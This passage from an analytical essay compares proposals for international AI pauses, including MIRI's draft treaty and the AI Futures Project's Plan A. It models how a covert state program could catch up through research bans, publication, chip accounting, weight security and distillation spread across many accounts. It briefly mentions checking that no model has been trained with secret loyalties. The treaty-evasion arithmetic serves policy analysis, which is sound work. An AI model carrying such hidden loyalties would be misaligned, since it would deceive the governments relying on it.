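Under Plan A, the ceiling is jointly raised, so the covert program has to catch up with a legal frontier that keeps advancing. Suppose each year's legal model takes three times as much compute as the last, with no change in legal methods. At a catch-up rate of 6, a program that starts with a tenfold shortfall would, after three years, match the legal frontier of two years earlier. With a fixed ceiling, the same program would by then lead everyone by a factor of between 2 and 6.6 in effective compute. The program's model would be about equally capable in both cases, and under the rising ceiling it would have 3.2 times the effective compute of the frozen model. Raising the ceiling therefore prevents the program from leading but does little to delay the date when it becomes dangerous,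 and it also brings legal developers closer to dangerous capabilities.

The choice between falling and rising ceilings also determines what happens when governments disagree. Under MIRI's draft, the head of a technical body could lower the limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China both approved it. If either refused, the old limit would return and legal capability could rise. In Plan A, a disagreement would presumably leave the ceiling where it was, which would give a covert program time to get ahead. One critic of the AI Futures Project's plan calls it only half a deal, because it explains how governments would see what everyone is doing but not how they would make decisions. One of the plan's authors replies in the project's discussion that it specifies research transparency and the threat to destroy one another's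 compute, and leaves governments to settle the rest case by case. He thinks even that would be much better than the present situation.

### Banning research or publishing it

MIRI's draft agreement would ban research that advances AI towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. MIRI worries that the compute needed for training could drop suddenly, as well as fall steadily. It cites an estimate that the Transformer alone reduced the compute needed 7.2-fold, or about two years' progress at once. A drop like that would leave no time to adjust the limits. MIRI also worries about approaches other than deep learning, which might need far less compute.

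Enforcers would interview researchers and protect whistleblowers. MIRI thinks this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Training runs above 10^22 FLOP could use only techniques on an approved list, so inspectors who found an unfamiliar technique would have evidence of illegal research. A covert program could still use methods that were public before the pause, and these may be enough for it to catch up. But a research ban would deprive it of later discoveries by others, so the frontier rate would depend on the program's own staff and chips.

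Plan A would slow research and publish what remains. Most legal progress would come from extra chips, because methods can leak. Suppose the effective compute of legal models rises 100-fold. If the whole gain came from chips, a covert program would get only better models to copy. If it came from published methods, the program could become up to 100 times as efficient without discovering anything. A reader of *Additional research for Plan A* asks what would stop a secret project from inventing the methods that everyone else has given up pursuing. Nothing would stop it, but the project would have to do that research alone.

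The strongest case for openness is that it would make legal development safer. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, writes in Planned Obsolescence that full transparency would make it much simpler to decide on rules and enforce them. She had recently helped produce a report on the risk that companies lose control of their AI. METR had to explain in advance how each question related to that risk, so it couldn't just ask companies to describe their training in detail. Companies could redact their answers, and for months only a small group at METR could discuss the material. With full transparency, any scientist could look for problems that nobody had thought to ask about, and rivals' researchers could point out a violation as it happened. Outsiders could also check that a company hadn't trained secret loyalties into a model that governments rely on.

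In the full version of the transparency system Cotra describes, anyone could see almost everything that a company's researchers see and could run the same experiments, including further training of the models. Only the weights and some private data would stay secret. This could help a covert program more than published papers do, because a program with few chips struggles to find out which ideas work at large scale, and legal laboratories would be running those tests in public. Cotra acknowledges that the world's most powerful companies would lose extremely valuable trade secrets and that the United States would lose much of its lead over China. She thinks a more limited system, based on outside auditors, is more likely.

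Participants in the AI Futures Project's discussion raise further objections to openness. One passes on the argument that openness could encourage research because the chance to publish attracts researchers, and that DeepMind and the early OpenAI allowed publication for this reason. Another worries that new techniques could make existing open-weight models dangerous. A third observes that governments can't take back what they have published, so secrecy is easier to reverse.

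The critic who thinks regulators could at most halve the pace of research is more confident that they could control chips, factories and factory equipment, because these are physical objects. Even halving the pace of research would be valuable. If the frontier rate would otherwise have been 3, a program that depended entirely on public research would take 4.2 years instead of 2.1 to get from parity to a tenfold lead. The delay would be shorter for a program that did some of its own research.

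One participant proposes secrecy instead of Plan A's transparency. Researchers would need security clearances, sharing advanced methods would be a serious crime, and Chinese and American officials would work inside each other's laboratories. A Plan A author objects that such limits on speech would make it harder for the public to judge AI's risks, though he is open to them if there is enough political will. The proposal would keep new methods from companies and smaller states, but not from the American and Chinese governments, which are the most likely to have a large covert program.

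Another option is to limit chips and leave most research alone. A participant who favours this expects it to gain 15 to 30 years in many cases, and Plan A accepts that it would be easier to enforce than the version it proposes. It would preserve legal developers' advantage over a covert program while both kept improving, so it suits a drafter who worries more about who leads than about when anyone reaches a dangerous level.

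### Weights, access and chips

Securing the weights is the most useful protection against early parity. Plan A would keep the models in guarded data centres with connections so slow that sending out the weights would take decades. For a 2.8-terabyte model to take 20 years to leak, the connection could carry only about 4.4 kilobytes, or several hundred words, a second. That might be enough for a research site, but a centre that serves millions of customers must send out far more, so it would need a way to tell answers from stolen weights.

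Restricting access to legal models can reduce distillation but probably can't stop it. If a covert program collected as many tokens as DeepSeek used to distil R1, and spread the collection over 10,000 accounts and 100 days, each account would take 4,000 tokens a day, which looks like ordinary use. To detect this, companies would have to examine what customers ask and share the results with one another. Another reason to freeze AI at a low level, according to MIRI, is that once a legal model can cause a catastrophe or do much of the work of AI research, governments have to control how people use models as well as how developers train them, which is much more intrusive.

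Enforcers also need to account for legal chips that leave service. MIRI's draft would require each country to register every cluster larger than 16 H100e within 120 days and to update the register every 90 days. A broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors certified its destruction. Otherwise, a covert program could replace its failed chips with working ones that their owners had falsely written off. The world had about 22 million H100e in 2025. If 1% disappeared this way each year, a covert program would gain 220,000 H100e annually, more than enough to replace the 132,000 that a program with 660,000 H100e would lose if a fifth of its chips failed.

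Destroying legal chips and the factories that make them would mainly hurt a covert program later, when it had to replace its own chips. The participant who proposes this thinks rebuilding the industry and training advanced models again would take 10 to 20 years. MIRI's researchers agree that a country could take a decade or more to break out of such an agreement, but they chose to keep existing chips because people could then go on using today's AI and governments would be more likely to sign. The participant expects his proposal to cause a large stock market crash, but he guesses that announcing Plan A would cause one 30% to 50% as large.

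### Whether a trailing state may build up to the frozen level

Under MIRI's limits, a country whose best model was well behind the frozen one could not legally train a model to match it, because a training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP is 500 times the top limit. The leading country could keep using its existing model. That would give the trailing country a strong reason to cheat or refuse to sign. Astral Codex Ten expects China to agree to Plan A partly because China is losing the race, so an enforced tie would improve its position. Buterin argues on other grounds that any limits should apply equally to everyone, since forcing terms on a rival combines the dangers of a race with those of concentrated power.

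Letting trailing states catch up gives up less than it seems to, because a lead over them is hard to preserve anyway. MIRI estimates that if the United States paused without China, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but didn't enforce the agreement elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. A covert program that starts from the frozen weights also gets a large lead only slightly sooner than one that has to catch up first.

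The way a state reaches parity matters more. If it trains its own model, it also gains experienced staff and working software for large runs, both of which it could move into a secret program. Giving it the frozen weights avoids that, but creates another copy that someone could steal or secretly improve. Access to the frozen model through monitored data centres would meet the state's economic needs while giving the least help to a covert program. A government that feared losing access in a crisis might refuse that offer, so a drafter may have to accept one of the riskier options to get its signature.

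### Restarting legal training

MIRI would lift the restrictions only after alignment researchers had solved problems reliably for years and experts agreed their methods worked. It also wants strong controls on misuse and a single, globally monitored development project. Leaders might have to decide sooner, weighing the risk that a covert project succeeds against the risk of ending the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

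If chip production continues during the pause, legal developers restart with far more compute than they had before. The next table assumes that their stock of chips grows 2.25-fold a year while their methods do not change. It also assumes that the covert program starts with a tenfold shortfall and a catch-up rate of 6, and that none of its chips fail. The figures show effective compute as a multiple of the frozen model's.

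| Length of pause | First legal run after the restart | Covert program, frontier rate 1.5 | Covert program, frontier rate 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 5 | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| 5 years | 58 | 4.5 | 59 |
| 10 years | 3,300 | 34 | 14,000 |

In most of these cases, legal developers retake the lead with one training run. The main exception is a ten-year pause with threefold annual progress, and even there the program's figure drops to about 1,750 if a fifth of its chips fail each year. But if a pause stopped chip production, legal developers would restart at 1 and the covert program would keep whatever lead it had.

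But the jump itself is dangerous, because going from 1 to 58 in a single run would add about 26 points on the Capabilities Index with no intermediate model to test. Raising the legal limit threefold every six months would allow testing at each step, but it would also keep the covert program ahead for longer. After five years at a frontier rate of 1.5, legal developers would need about ten months to overtake the covert program. At a rate of 3, they would need 3.7 years.

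The government behind the covert program may also own a large share of the legal chips, but these comparisons treat the program only as a rival to the legal developers. After five years at the lower frontier rate, the program's methods could be up to 45 times as efficient as those the leaders used before the pause. If the government then used those methods on its legal chips, it could reach an effective compute of 2,600, while rivals with as many chips reached 58. Forethought likewise warns that unused software improvements accumulate during a pause along with the chips. A research ban increases this advantage because law-abiding rivals restart with old methods, whereas under Plan A they would have had access to all the published ones.

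MIRI's list of approved techniques could reduce the danger if it stayed in force after the restart. Inspectors from both countries would check the code before each large run, so a government would have to disclose a secret method before openly using it at full scale. The list would not help if the agreement collapsed, because neither country would let the inspectors in.
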